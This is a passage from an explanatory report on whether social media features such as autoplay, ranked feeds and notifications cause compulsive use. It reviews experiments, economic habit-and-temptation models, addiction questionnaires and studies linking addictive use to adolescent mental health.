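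Notifications also prompt less phone use than many people assume. Heitmayer and Lahlou (2021) had 37 people wear small cameras and then reviewed the footage with them. The users had started 89% of their interactions with the phone without any alert. This doesn't settle how much notifications matter, because people may check their phones unprompted after years of finding something new there.

### Where the time goes instead

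A feature that adds 20 minutes to one app does not necessarily add 20 minutes to a person's total screen time. Platformer's *How the chronological feed is making a comeback* reports that many people in the election study who lost their ranked feed moved to rivals such as YouTube and TikTok.

The most detailed figures come from an experiment for the antitrust case against Meta. Researchers paid a random group of users to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram and tracked what they did with their phones instead. According to ProMarket, the study included 6,000 people and the payment was $4 an hour. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* that 39% of the time given up on Facebook, and 29% of the time given up on Instagram, went to activities off the phone. The rest went to other apps. Games took the largest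 share of this time for Facebook, and YouTube took the largest share for Instagram.

Meta had an interest in these results because its defence was that it competes with everything else people do with their time, and Goodman and colleagues worked on its behalf in the case. But an independent experiment had similar results. When Aridor (2021) blocked Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones, the participants moved to a wide range of other apps and also spent more time away from their devices.

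If these proportions held for changes to a single feature, a change that cut a person's Instagram use by 20 minutes a day would cut their total phone use by about six minutes. The true reduction in screen time could be smaller, because a phone tracker would count an evening in front of the television as time offline. It could also be larger if every app made the same change at once, since the alternatives would become less absorbing too. A company that removes autoplay on its own loses all the viewing time that autoplay added, but its users' total screen time may fall by less.

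### Why short tests can mislead

Many of these experiments lasted weeks, and effects can grow, fade or reverse over longer periods. In an internal Facebook test that Platformer describes, the effect of a chronological feed grew over time, as people visited less often, posted less and spent fewer minutes there, possibly because people who post less leave their friends with less to read, and those friends then use Facebook less too. In Facebook's test of fewer notifications, the effect instead weakened over time.

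Changes in habit can also outlast a test. After Aridor lifted the block on Instagram, participants who had lost access used the app less than they had before the block. Time on the app after a break therefore depends partly on the break, and a comparison made too soon after a design change may reflect old routines more than the new design.

The feed also keeps learning. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that a campaign of bedtime reminders increased late-night use, and that the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign because the software had learned from people's responses. Researchers can therefore mistake the initial effect of a change for its final effect, even in a well-run experiment.

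### Better videos or weaker brakes

None of these results is enough to show harm, because making an app worse also reduces the time people spend on it. Facebook's test of withholding adverts showed that adverts reduce use in this way, and a chronological feed may do the same. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* points out that people in the election study liked the content of the chronological feed less and saw more from untrustworthy sources, so they may have left because it was dull.

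Defenders of personalisation argue that recommender systems raise use only because they find things people like. There is good evidence for part of this. Better recommendations increase use even on Netflix, which depends mainly on subscriptions and so gains much less than Facebook does from an extra half-hour of viewing. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), about two months of improvements to Netflix's recommender raised the number of days on which members played something by 0.21%, and the effect held steady or grew. The judge in the Meta case similarly concluded that, with Reels, Meta was giving customers what they wanted, even though in surveys they had asked for more posts from friends.

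That conclusion treats time spent as the measure of what people want. Time spent was a reasonable way to decide which apps compete, which was the issue in the case, but it can't settle whether people stay because they want to or because they fail to stop. Critics have a reason to suspect that people fail to stop. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023) discusses the argument that cognitive biases are strongest in fast, intuitive choices. If so, software trained on passive behaviour, such as lingering on a post, would learn more from people's impulses than from their considered preferences.

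If a feed has better content, people should choose to open the app more often as well as stay longer on each visit, so comparing the two would help to tell the explanations apart. In the Reels figures, visit length rose more than the number of visits. Time rose by about 48% and openings by a little over 10%, so each visit became roughly a third longer (1.48 ÷ 1.10 = 1.35). This is only a hint, because watching a video takes longer than glancing at a photograph, however much the user enjoys either.

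Autoplay gives a clearer test because better content cannot explain its effect. The next episode is the same whether it starts by itself or the viewer has to press a button, and a viewer who badly wanted it would press the button. Sessions became 17.6 minutes shorter without autoplay, which suggests that the last part of many sessions was worth very little to viewers, or at least that they hadn't decided to watch it. But viewers may still be glad they saw an episode they wouldn't have started themselves, so their view of it the next morning matters too.

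The same approach would work for ranking. A platform could give people a month with each feed, then ask them to choose one for the following month, with neither as the default. If they used the ranked feed more and chose to keep it, the defence would look strong. If they used it more but chose the other feed, it would be hard to attribute the extra time to better content.

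## How repeated use becomes habit and loss of control

Autoplay can lengthen a session the first time someone uses it, but claims of compulsive use also concern how weeks of use change a person's later behaviour. Researchers have two main accounts of this change. Psychologists describe how people learn from rewards, such as likes, and adjust how often they act. Economists describe how past use increases the desire for more, and how temptation then leads people to use a platform more than they had planned. Only the economic account includes a gap between plan and behaviour. Someone who posts more often because her photographs have become popular has learned from reward, but she may still be doing what she intended.

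### Learning from likes

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a person receives and the reward she expected. Suppose she expects 20 likes for a photograph and gets 30, an error of +10. She then raises her expectation by a fraction of the error. Psychologists call this fraction the learning rate, and if it is 0.1, she expects 21 likes next time. If every photograph gets 30 likes, her expectation climbs towards 30 and the errors shrink towards zero. If the number of likes keeps changing unpredictably, which psychologists call variable reward, the errors continue.

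Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether this kind of learning explains when people post. They borrowed a theory about rats pressing levers for food. Rats press faster when food has been coming at a higher rate, because each pause then costs them more. For social media the prediction error becomes:

δ = R − C/τ − R̄τ

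R is the number of likes a post receives, τ is the time since the previous post, C is how much the user minds the effort of posting, and R̄ is her running estimate of how rewarding posting has been. The effort term, C/τ, is large when she posts in quick succession. The waiting term, R̄τ, grows the longer she waits to post, and grows faster if her posts usually do well. After each post, the error changes both R̄ and her usual gap between posts.

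The data covered more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest used forums on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. For roughly 70% of the Instagram users, the learning model fit the timing of posts better than a model in which each person posts at a steady average rate and ignores likes. Their gaps between posts were about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter when the estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%.

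Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment, because something else, such as a holiday, could lead people both to post more often and to get more likes. They had 176 people post memes during a 25-minute online session and receive likes that supposedly came from other participants. Halfway through, the researchers raised or lowered the number of likes. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when each post earned 0 to 9 likes than when it earned 10 to 19. Likes therefore affect posting, but the effect was fairly modest even though the average number of likes more than tripled.

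Reward learning also seems to be only part of the explanation. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, compared seven models on the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. They explored part of the sample first, then preregistered their analysis and repeated it on the rest. The best models combined reward learning with habit, defined here as continuing to post at one's recent pace regardless of likes. They also fitted the data better than Lindström's model.

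People who posted more often relied more on habit, as Turner and colleagues had predicted, but the correlation was only about 0.11. Younger users and women adjusted more to likes, while older users and men were slightly more habitual. This is some evidence against the idea that teenagers are the most habitual users, although the average age in the sample was 36. The researchers found no relationship between habit and how happy people said they were.

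None of this measures loss of control. Lindström and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether intense use is addictive. In their model, a user who posts more quickly when likes are frequent is sensibly weighing the effort of posting against the reward she would miss by waiting.

### From posting to scrolling

People now spend most of their time on these platforms watching strangers' videos, and how they post for likes is weak evidence of how they watch. Likes are a countable reward from other people, often received hours after the post. The reward for scrolling is whatever enjoyment the next video brings, which logs don't record directly. Swiping also takes much less effort than posting.

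Even the measure of learning, the time between actions, does not carry over from posting to scrolling. A shorter gap between posts suggests that posting has been rewarding, whereas faster swiping usually suggests that the videos have been dull. Turner and colleagues think researchers could adapt their model to scrolling, but leave this for future work.

The popular comparison of feeds with slot machines has a similar weakness. A slot machine pays out on a variable-ratio schedule, in which the reward comes after an unpredictable number of actions but at a steady average rate. Such unpredictable rewards are good at keeping animals and people responding. A feed resembles this in that some swipes bring a wonderful video and many bring a forgettable one. *Aligning social media design with adolescent brain development* lists "intermittent reinforcement schedules" among the things platforms employ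 and treats the point as established. But *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a paper on status, identity and polarisation, finds no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms implement a variable-ratio schedule, and accepts only that feedback on platforms is variable and intermittent.

The comparison between feeds and slot machines may also be inexact. A slot machine's operator sets the odds without regard to what a player likes, whereas a feed ranks videos by how much each user will probably engage with them, so a dull video is often a failed prediction. Perfect predictions would remove most of the uncertainty about whether the next video will be good. If the comparison were exact, people would then find the feed easier to leave, which seems unlikely, though nobody knows.

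A platform could test the comparison with slot machines by showing two groups videos of the same average appeal. One group would get consistently good videos, and the other a mixture of excellent and boring ones. If the second group scrolled for longer, and especially if they exceeded their planned time by more, that would be evidence that unpredictable rewards help keep people scrolling.

### Habit and temptation in one model

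The economic account focuses on time spent using apps and much less on mental processes. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022) defines addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Habit formation means that using an app more today increases the desire to use it later. A self-control problem means using it more than one would have chosen in advance.

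Their model can be written with two equations. The first describes the habit stock, a running total of past use that fades with time:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here xₜ is use in the current period, sₜ is the habit stock at the start of it, and ρ is the share that survives into the next period. The other equation gives the amount of use:

xₜ = b + λsₜ + g

With no habit and no temptation, a person would use the apps for a time b. Each unit of her habit stock, sₜ, adds λ to her use, so if she planned ahead she would choose b + λsₜ. Temptation makes her use the apps for g longer than that.

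This simplified version assumes that people decide how much to use their phones without thinking about the habit they are building. Allcott and colleagues also estimate a fuller version in which people can take the habit into account. The results are nearly the same, because participants in their experiment hardly considered it.

### Paying people to use their phones less

The experiment ran from March to July 2020. Allcott and colleagues recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts that did not reveal the subject, and analysed data from the 1,933 who finished. Each participant installed an Android app that recorded which other app was on the screen. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants initially used for an average of 153 minutes a day in total.

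To measure habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants money to use the apps less for three weeks. They paid $50 for every hour cut from average daily use, up to $150, or about $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the group that received no offer. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the paid group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less, and in the three weeks after that for 12 minutes less. If use depended only on current incentives, the difference would have disappeared when the payments stopped.

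To measure temptation, they gave a separately randomised 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Using it was optional and unpaid. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so people had to choose before they were tempted. Most could postpone a limit once they hit it, some only after a wait of up to 20 minutes. About 89% set limits tight enough to have cut their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People spent about half of the saved time on other apps on their phones.

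People kept their limits for six weeks after the last survey, and they would give up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for another three weeks. Politeness towards the researchers, who had walked them through setting the limits, does not easily explain either result. People who expect to follow their own plans have no reason to pay for a tool that holds them to those plans. Allcott and colleagues do agree that simply offering the tool would probably have had a smaller effect.

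Participants without limits or payments underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just told them their recent average. People who were going to be paid correctly predicted that they would use the apps less even after the money ended, so they understood that use is habit-forming. Yet they barely cut down in the weeks before the payments began, although starting early would have made the later reduction easier. Their early reduction was only 12% of what the model predicts for someone who takes full account of habit.

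### How 24 minutes become 48

The experiment provides estimates for the two equations, with each period lasting three weeks. Habit stock keeps about 30% of its value from one period to the next (ρ = 0.299), and each unit of stock adds 1.15 minutes of daily use (λ = 1.15). The tool cut use by 24 minutes a day in its first three weeks, and Allcott and colleagues treat this reduction as the size of the temptation, g.

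Someone who would use the apps for 105 minutes a day without temptation uses them for about 130 in the first three-week period if temptation adds 24 minutes. Those 24 minutes add about 7 to her habit stock (0.299 × 24), which raises her daily use in the next period by about 8 minutes (1.15 × 7), to 138. The larger excess adds still more to the stock, and her use rises to 143 and then 147 minutes in the following periods. Because the stock also fades, the increases get smaller, and her use levels off at 153 minutes.

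The levels at which use settles can be compared with and without each force:

| Minutes a day in the long run | Without temptation | With temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Without habit | 54 | 78 |
| With habit | 105 | 153 |

Temptation alone adds 24 minutes of social media use. When habit is also present, the same temptation adds 48 minutes, because habit nearly doubles any lasting change in use. The paper's best-known result, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, comes from dividing those 48 minutes by the total of 153.

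The observed 16% is better supported than the modelled 31%. If the doubling works as the model implies, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened during the experiment, from 24 minutes to about 41 by the fourth three-week period. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week. Allcott and colleagues note this discrepancy and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to payments and to limits. Either could be true, but the experiment did not show anyone's overuse doubling. The estimate of ρ, which measures how quickly habits fade, is also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.11 to 0.49.

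The true figure could also be higher. The calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation, but many users postponed them. Most of the alternative assumptions that Allcott and colleagues tried gave larger estimates, as did adjusting the sample to look more like the American population. On the other hand, browser use averaged 44 minutes a day, and some of that was presumably shopping, reading or work rather than social media.

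Participants also varied widely around the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy paper that revisits the experiment, estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also stress how much has changed since 2020. Short videos have spread across the platforms, and the study did not include TikTok. All participants were adults, with an average age of 34, and results were similar for those under 30. Teenagers may have weaker self-control and less insight into it, so the problem could be larger for them, but this is an inference from what is known about adolescence, not a finding of the experiment.

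### When the feed adapts as well

In the economic model, temptation stays the same from week to week. A real feed adapts to each user's behaviour, so the temptation may grow as the software gets better at predicting what she cannot resist. This adaptation might explain some of the persistence that Allcott and colleagues attribute to habit. If a user hardly opens an app for three weeks, the software has little recent data about her, and she may find the feed a little less absorbing when she returns. Their paper lists other possible causes, such as friendships on the platform that lapse when a person is away.

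Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, looked for a habit stock within single sessions of short-video viewing. They used logs from 10,000 volunteers on one platform and 1,411 users of Kuaishou. They scored each video by adding the predicted chance of a click to the share of the video that the user watched. This score rose with the amount the user had already watched in the session. They estimated that the build-up lasted 6.7 minutes in one dataset and 4.9 in the other before fatigue set in. Data from an online shop showed almost no such pattern.

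Xu and colleagues describe the build-up in engagement during a session as addiction, but the logs don't show whether anyone wanted to stop, and a good film would probably produce a similar curve. Engagement could rise because the feed is adapting to the user's mood. It could also appear to rise because people who dislike the first few videos leave, so those still watching at minute five are the ones enjoying themselves.

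Other researchers have studied the adaptation by simulating both sides. In *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025) built artificial users who combine habit with planning:

value of an action = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

The habitual value of an action comes from past rewards, and its planned value comes from working out where it leads. A simulated recommender offers the user one of four items, records whether she accepts it and gradually learns which item works best. In this simulation, short use is fairly harmless, but long use can have bad after-effects. Users with a higher β, who planned more, found the best long-run strategy more often. When the researchers hid the healthy state from users, many more of them failed to find that strategy.

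Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) extended the simulation in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*. When the recommender only maximised engagement, simulated users who found most content addictive mostly ended up overusing the platform, while those who found most content non-addictive gradually left. Few users settled into moderate use. The researchers then added a second module, which was rewarded when a user declined content and penalised when the user stayed too long. This reduced overuse, but many users eventually quit altogether, which a company would probably not want. When both modules learned from every interaction, moderate use became much more common and more stable.

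These simulations show that a feed trained only on acceptance can trap a habitual user without anyone intending it, and that adding a second objective could help. They cannot show how often this happens to real people, because the researchers built in the after-effects and chose how much of the content was addictive. The earlier simulation also counted any user who did not follow the best strategy as "addicted", a definition so broad that it would include most people.

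Xu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which language models trained on their addiction measure stood in for users. Feeds with a wider mix of video categories lowered the measure. But the measure tracks rising engagement, so a feed that was just more boring would presumably lower it too.

### Habit without harm

Habits are often useful, and defenders of the platforms can fairly say that forming one is not in itself a harm. Someone may check a gardening group every morning because she has learned which members give good advice and made friends there, so that each visit makes the next more worthwhile. In economists' long-standing model of "rational addiction", people form such habits knowingly and are content with the result. Allcott and colleagues accept that habit formation alone is not irrational.

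In the table above, habit raises use from 54 to 105 minutes a day even without temptation, and in the model, none of those 51 minutes come from a self-control problem. So even large persistence after a payment ends is not enough to show addiction. The case for addiction depends on the other half of the experiment, in which people chose limits in advance and gave up money to keep them.

The 51 minutes may still be harmful. Participants knew that use was habit-forming but mostly ignored this when deciding how much to use their phones, so they were not building the habit as knowingly as the rational model requires. Whether they are worse off for it depends on how accumulated past use directly affects their lives, which could be through closer friendships or through restlessness. The experiment could not measure this effect, so Allcott and colleagues do not attempt a full account of whether people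 are better or worse off.

By a rough estimate, the cost of temptation is surprisingly small, at about 22 cents a day. Paying people $2.50 an hour to reduce their use cut it by 56 minutes a day, so a charge of about $1.09 an hour would cut it by 24 minutes, back to the level they would have chosen in advance. By the user's own standards, the first unplanned minute costs almost nothing and the last costs the full rate of $1.09 an hour. The average is half that rate, which over 24 minutes comes to about 22 cents. People would give up many of these minutes for very little money, but would not much regret them either. The estimate leaves out any harm that builds up over time, and the average is a poor guide to the cost for somebody who loses two hours a day.

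Reviews of short-video use make a similar distinction. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* describes feeds that make continuing easier than stopping, but separates routine use from the dysregulated use it may become for some people. In *Social media addiction and the Digital Services Act*, Mbioh (2026) argues that the EU law permits habit-forming features unless they lead to serious harm, and criticises it for not covering milder compulsive behaviour.

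Economists define addiction much more broadly than psychiatrists do. The economists' definition has no minimum, so a person with a habit who exceeds her planned use by ten minutes a day is slightly addicted, in the same sense as one who exceeds it by two hours. Psychiatrists diagnosing a gambling disorder also look for other signs, such as gambling that persists despite harmful consequences.

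## When heavy use counts as addiction

Psychiatrists have no official diagnosis of social media addiction. Neither of the two manuals they mainly use, the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD-11) and the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5-TR), includes the condition. Velez, Rached and colleagues (2026) confirm this in *Social Media Use in Youth*, a guide for American psychiatrists. Researchers usually write of "problematic use" instead, partly to avoid treating routine behaviour as an illness.

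ICD-11 includes gaming disorder. The diagnosis requires that a person has lost control over gaming, increasingly puts it ahead of other interests, and continues despite bad consequences. The pattern must also seriously impair the person's life, normally for at least 12 months. The definition sets no minimum number of hours. DSM-5-TR lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs further study. The only non-drug addiction it lists as a full diagnosis is gambling disorder.

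A psychiatrist might still be able to diagnose a severe case of social media use under ICD-11's residual category, "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours". Kuntz (2026) suggests in *Engineered Addiction* that social media use could fit it, despite gaps in the evidence.

The DSM does not list social media addiction, so researchers have no agreed standard for deciding who is addicted, and their estimates of how many people are addicted vary enormously as a result. A lawyer for Meta told a New Mexico jury that social media addiction is "not a thing" because it is missing from the DSM. The American Psychiatric Association disagreed, saying in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Meta really wants you to believe* that the missing diagnosis "does not mean it doesn't exist". The association seems right, since some people had presumably lost control of their gaming before ICD-11 recognised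 gaming disorder.

### Six symptoms and a cut-off

The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale is one of the most widely used questionnaires. It has one question for each of the six components that the psychologist Mark Griffiths considers common to all addictions:

| Component | What the question asks about |
|---|---|
| Salience | Thinking about social media a lot, or planning when to use it |
| Tolerance | Feeling an urge to use it more and more |
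| Mood modification | Using it to forget personal problems |
| Relapse | Trying to cut down and failing |
| Withdrawal | Becoming restless or troubled when unable to use it |
| Conflict | Using it so much that work or studies suffer |

People answer each question from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often), so totals run from 6 to 30. *Is Social Media Misuse A Bad Habit or Harmful Addiction?*, a report for psychiatrists, gives 24 as the usual warning score. Other researchers have used a cut-off of 19, or answers of 3 or more on at least four questions.

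Suppose four students give these answers, in the order of the table above:

| Student | Answers | Total | 24 or more? | 19 or more? | At least 3 on four questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 2 | 24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | 5, 5, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 18 | No | No | Yes |
| Dev | 2, 2, 1, 5, 4, 4 | 18 | No | No | No |

Depending on the rule, 25%, 50% or 75% of this group count as addicted. All three rules miss Dev, who keeps failing to cut down, feels restless without social media and neglects his studies. Two of them classify Ben as addicted, though he reports almost no restlessness or harm and only thinks about social media constantly. According to Velez and colleagues, recent research links relapse, withdrawal, conflict and mood modification more strongly to clinical problems than it does salience and tolerance, but a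 simple total gives all six the same weight.

Real surveys vary almost as much. Cheng, Lau and colleagues (2021) pooled studies from 32 countries and found an average prevalence of 5% under the strictest criteria for addiction and 25% under the loosest. Velez and colleagues cite another pooled estimate of 17%. A *Lancet Psychiatry* commission, summarised in Healthcare in Europe's *Problematic internet use* (2026), concluded that over 10% of the world's population may be affected, but its definition also covered online shopping, compulsive searches about health and some sexual behaviour.

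The largest school survey is more useful because pupils everywhere answer the same questions and the survey is repeated. The World Health Organization's European office reported in 2024 on nearly 280,000 pupils aged 11, 13 and 15 in 44 countries and regions. It found problematic social media use in 11% of them in 2022 (13% of girls and 9% of boys), up from 7% in 2018. The survey classed pupils as problematic users if they answered yes to at least six of the nine questions on the Social Media Disorder Scale, which is adapted from the DSM's proposed criteria for gaming disorder. The rise is harder to dismiss than the level because the cut-off stayed the same. However, the pandemic came between the two surveys and may explain part of the rise.

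In the same survey, 36% of pupils said they were in constant online contact with friends, so most of the heaviest communicators did not meet the threshold. Velez and colleagues describe a similar distinction in a pooled analysis. Young people who used social media intensely but not problematically reported more support from friends than less active users. Problematic users reported less family support and less satisfaction with life and school. Counting all heavy users as addicted would combine two groups whose lives seem to differ considerably.

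### Why sceptics distrust the label

Many people who call themselves addicted have few symptoms of addiction. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) summarises research in which the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American adults who used Instagram. Of these users, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted to it and 5% substantially agreed, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood conclude that most excessive use is a habit.

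The gap is smaller than it appears. Most of the 18% agreed only somewhat, and people also call themselves addicted to coffee or crosswords without meaning that they are ill. Counting only those who agreed more strongly, the gap is between roughly 19 people and eight. The 2% also depends on a cut-off, as every prevalence figure does. The participants were 44 years old on average, so the result is weak evidence about teenagers. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychologist Natalia Martín-María calls for the study to be repeated with people aged 12 to 30.

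Anderson and Wood partly blame the news. They found 4,383 American articles over three years that mentioned "social media addiction" and only 50 that mentioned "social media habit". This comparison is a little unfair, since few writers would think to use the phrase "social media habit". Their experiment is better evidence that the label matters. Among 824 other Instagram users, those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed themselves and Instagram more. But the experiment measured only what people felt just after the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the label changes how much they later use the app.

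Anderson told Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that people shouldn't feel bad if their use is hard to control, because "It's designed that way." Someone can reject the word "addiction" and still think that the platforms cause a loss of control.

Satchell and colleagues (2021) criticised social media addiction questionnaires by parodying them. They took questions from popular scales, replaced social media with spending time with friends in person, and gave the result to 807 people. The new scale passed several of the usual statistical tests. For example, people gave similar answers four weeks later, and their scores were related to their personalities in plausible ways. The usual scoring method classified 69% of the participants as addicted to spending time with friends.

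The parody shows that a questionnaire can meet statistical standards without measuring an illness. Thinking about an activity often and feeling better while doing it are signs of addiction, but also of enjoyment. The parody is a weaker objection to questions about relapse and conflict. A person who repeatedly tries to see her friends less, fails, and loses her job over it probably does have a problem, even if such people are rare.

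People are also bad at reporting how much they use their devices. Parry and colleagues (2021) compared self-reports with logged use across dozens of studies and found a correlation of only 0.38, which means self-reports explained about 14% of the variation in logged use (0.38² = 0.14). Scores on questionnaires about problematic use had an even weaker correlation with logged use, at 0.25.

The first of these correlations is a serious problem for research that relies on remembered hours. The second is less serious, because the questionnaires are meant to measure control and distress, which may differ greatly between two people who both spend three hours a day on TikTok. But researchers can check remembered hours against a log, and they have no equally simple way to check whether someone was restless without her phone. Some errors are probably in the opposite direction from those Anderson and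 Wood describe. Velez and colleagues explain that researchers created a parents' version of the Social Media Disorder Scale because some adolescents deny their symptoms.

### Addictive use and suicidal behaviour

These questionnaires have faults, but the best reason to take them seriously is that high scores go with serious problems. In *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (2025), the psychiatry researcher Yunyu Xiao and colleagues followed 4,285 American children from about age 10 to 14. In the second, third and fourth years, the children answered questions on topics such as compulsive use and distress when they had no access. The researchers grouped them by how their scores changed. Nearly a third had scores for social media or phones that rose from age 11.

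Children whose addictive use of social media rose were 2.14 times as likely to show suicidal behaviour as those whose scores stayed low, and children with high scores that peaked were 2.39 times as likely. Total screen time at age 10 was unrelated to suicidal behaviour. The Star's *Real risk to youth mental health is ‘addictive use’, not screen time* (2025), a reprinted *New York Times* report, also reports that 5.1% of all the children had attempted suicide or prepared to, and 17.9% had thought about suicide.

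Even a doubled risk can be low in absolute terms. If 3.5% of the low-scoring children showed suicidal behaviour, about 7.5% of the rising group would. Differences in symptoms such as anxiety and low mood were also small. The largest, for video games, was about 0.2 standard deviations (two points on the symptom scale).

Xiao told the newspaper that addictive use is "actually the root cause, instead of time". Her study cannot establish this, and her own institution, Weill Cornell Medicine, acknowledges in *Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time* that the study does not prove addictive use causes mental health problems. Something else may cause both. The psychologist Amy Orben says in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at addictive screen use* that poor self-control, for example, could make a child more likely both to overuse her phone and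 to become unwell.

The cause could also run the other way, with distressed children turning to their phones. Lisa Henderson, another psychologist, points out that the study did not directly test for this. The order of events is of only limited help in ruling it out, because the last measurement of addictive use came in the same year as the assessment of suicidal behaviour. A child who became suicidal at 13 and then retreated into Instagram could have ended up in the rising group. In the case of gaming, *Associations in Both Directions Between Internet Gaming Disorder and Suicidal Ideation*, a one-year study of Chinese adolescents, found that gaming disorder predicted later suicidal thoughts and attempts, and vice versa. Both links weakened after the researchers adjusted for mental health.

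Xiao's study does not show that time spent is harmless. It compared addictive use measured up to age 14 with screen time measured at 10, and the psychologist Jean Twenge told *The New York Times* that a child's screen time at those two ages probably has little in common. Jason Nagata, a paediatrician, had found a link over two years between each additional hour of screen time and about 9% higher odds of problems. He was not surprised that such a link would fade over four years.

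A doctor can use a high score as a warning sign even without knowing its cause. The psychologist Chris Ferguson reads the study this way, and thinks the underlying problem is usually at school or in the family. The implications for treatment are much less clear. Xiao herself says that nobody knows whether taking a child's phone away would help, and that the conflict over it might make things worse.

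### Withdrawal, tolerance and failed attempts to stop

If heavy use is like a drug addiction, people should feel worse when they stop, at least at first. Stieger and Lewetz (2018) asked 152 people to give up social media for a week and surveyed them repeatedly through their phones. Craving and boredom rose only slightly, and 59% of participants used social media at least once during the week. Wadsley and Ihssen (2023) ran a similar test with 51 people and found no increase in craving. Participants' good and bad moods both weakened.

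These reactions are mild compared with alcohol withdrawal, which can cause seizures. Anyone might also feel bored after losing a favourite pastime. But the participants were mostly ordinary users, and if only a few per cent of people are addicted, a group of 51 might include just one or two. Averages from such groups can't show whether a minority suffers badly. Clinicians do describe such cases. Esther Rincón, a psychologist who spoke to Science Media Centre Spain, sees no problem with scrolling in bed every night, but begins to worry when missing one night leaves a person restless or irritable.

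The evidence on tolerance is weaker. Tolerance means that a person needs more of something to get the same effect, so rising use alone does not prove it. Someone may use TikTok more each month because its recommendations are improving or because more of her friends have joined. The habit formation that economists measure does not prove tolerance either. To prove it, researchers would have to show that an hour of scrolling gives a person less relief or pleasure than it once did, and that she scrolls longer to compensate. They cannot use the Bergen question about an urge to use social media "more and more" to distinguish tolerance from other reasons for rising use.

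Failed attempts to stop are more informative, because they show a conflict between what a person intends and what she does. The 59% who lapsed in Stieger and Lewetz's study are a poor example, because stopping was the researchers' idea and some may have needed to answer a message. Many participants in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment are a better example, because they broke limits they had chosen for themselves. Those limits still reduced use on average, so for most of them the loss of control was partial.

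### Depression, ADHD and what came first

Many people with problematic use also have another condition, such as depression, anxiety or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Rincón says that patients rarely come to her complaining of an addiction to Instagram. They usually come about something else, and the excessive use emerges later. One view is that heavy use is only a symptom of the other condition. *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act* (Mbioh, 2025) argues that lonely, anxious or depressed people often use social media to cope, because it offers comfort and company they lack elsewhere. If so, turning off autoplay would do little for them.

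Velez and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Sam, an imagined 15-year-old who spends six to eight hours a day in online communities of anime fans. He feels understood there, and finds his classmates unpredictable and frightening. His anxiety grows as he sees less of his classmates, and it worsens when his parents try to limit his screen time. His anxiety may well have driven him online, but his use now seems to be sustaining it. It may be impossible to say which problem is the real one, and treating only one could fail.

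Boer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 543 Dutch adolescents three times and found that problematic social media use predicted later increases in ADHD symptoms. The symptoms did not predict later problematic use, although impulsive people presumably find it harder to put a phone down. The amount of use did not predict later symptoms. This is some evidence that loss of control matters apart from the amount of use, but the questionnaires for problematic use and ADHD overlap. A teenager who neglects her homework for Instagram may score higher on both, so a single change in her behaviour can look like one problem leading to another.

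Fischer (2026) reports in *Why We Can't Stop* that the psychologist Matthias Brand and his colleagues have found empirical support for a model that includes both individual vulnerability and learning. They apply it to gaming, shopping and pornography as well as social media. The *Lancet Psychiatry* commission also concluded that individual vulnerability cannot fully explain problematic use, and that infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications can reinforce it.

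A platform may still be responsible for harm to a user who had an existing condition. If an app keeps most people up for five extra minutes and a depressed teenager up for two hours, her depression explains why she is affected more than others, but the app may still be the reason she is awake. Mbioh accepts something close to this, describing engagement features as multiplying an existing risk. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much changing the design would help the most vulnerable users, and observational studies are poorly suited to answering that question.

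### Compulsive use without a diagnosis

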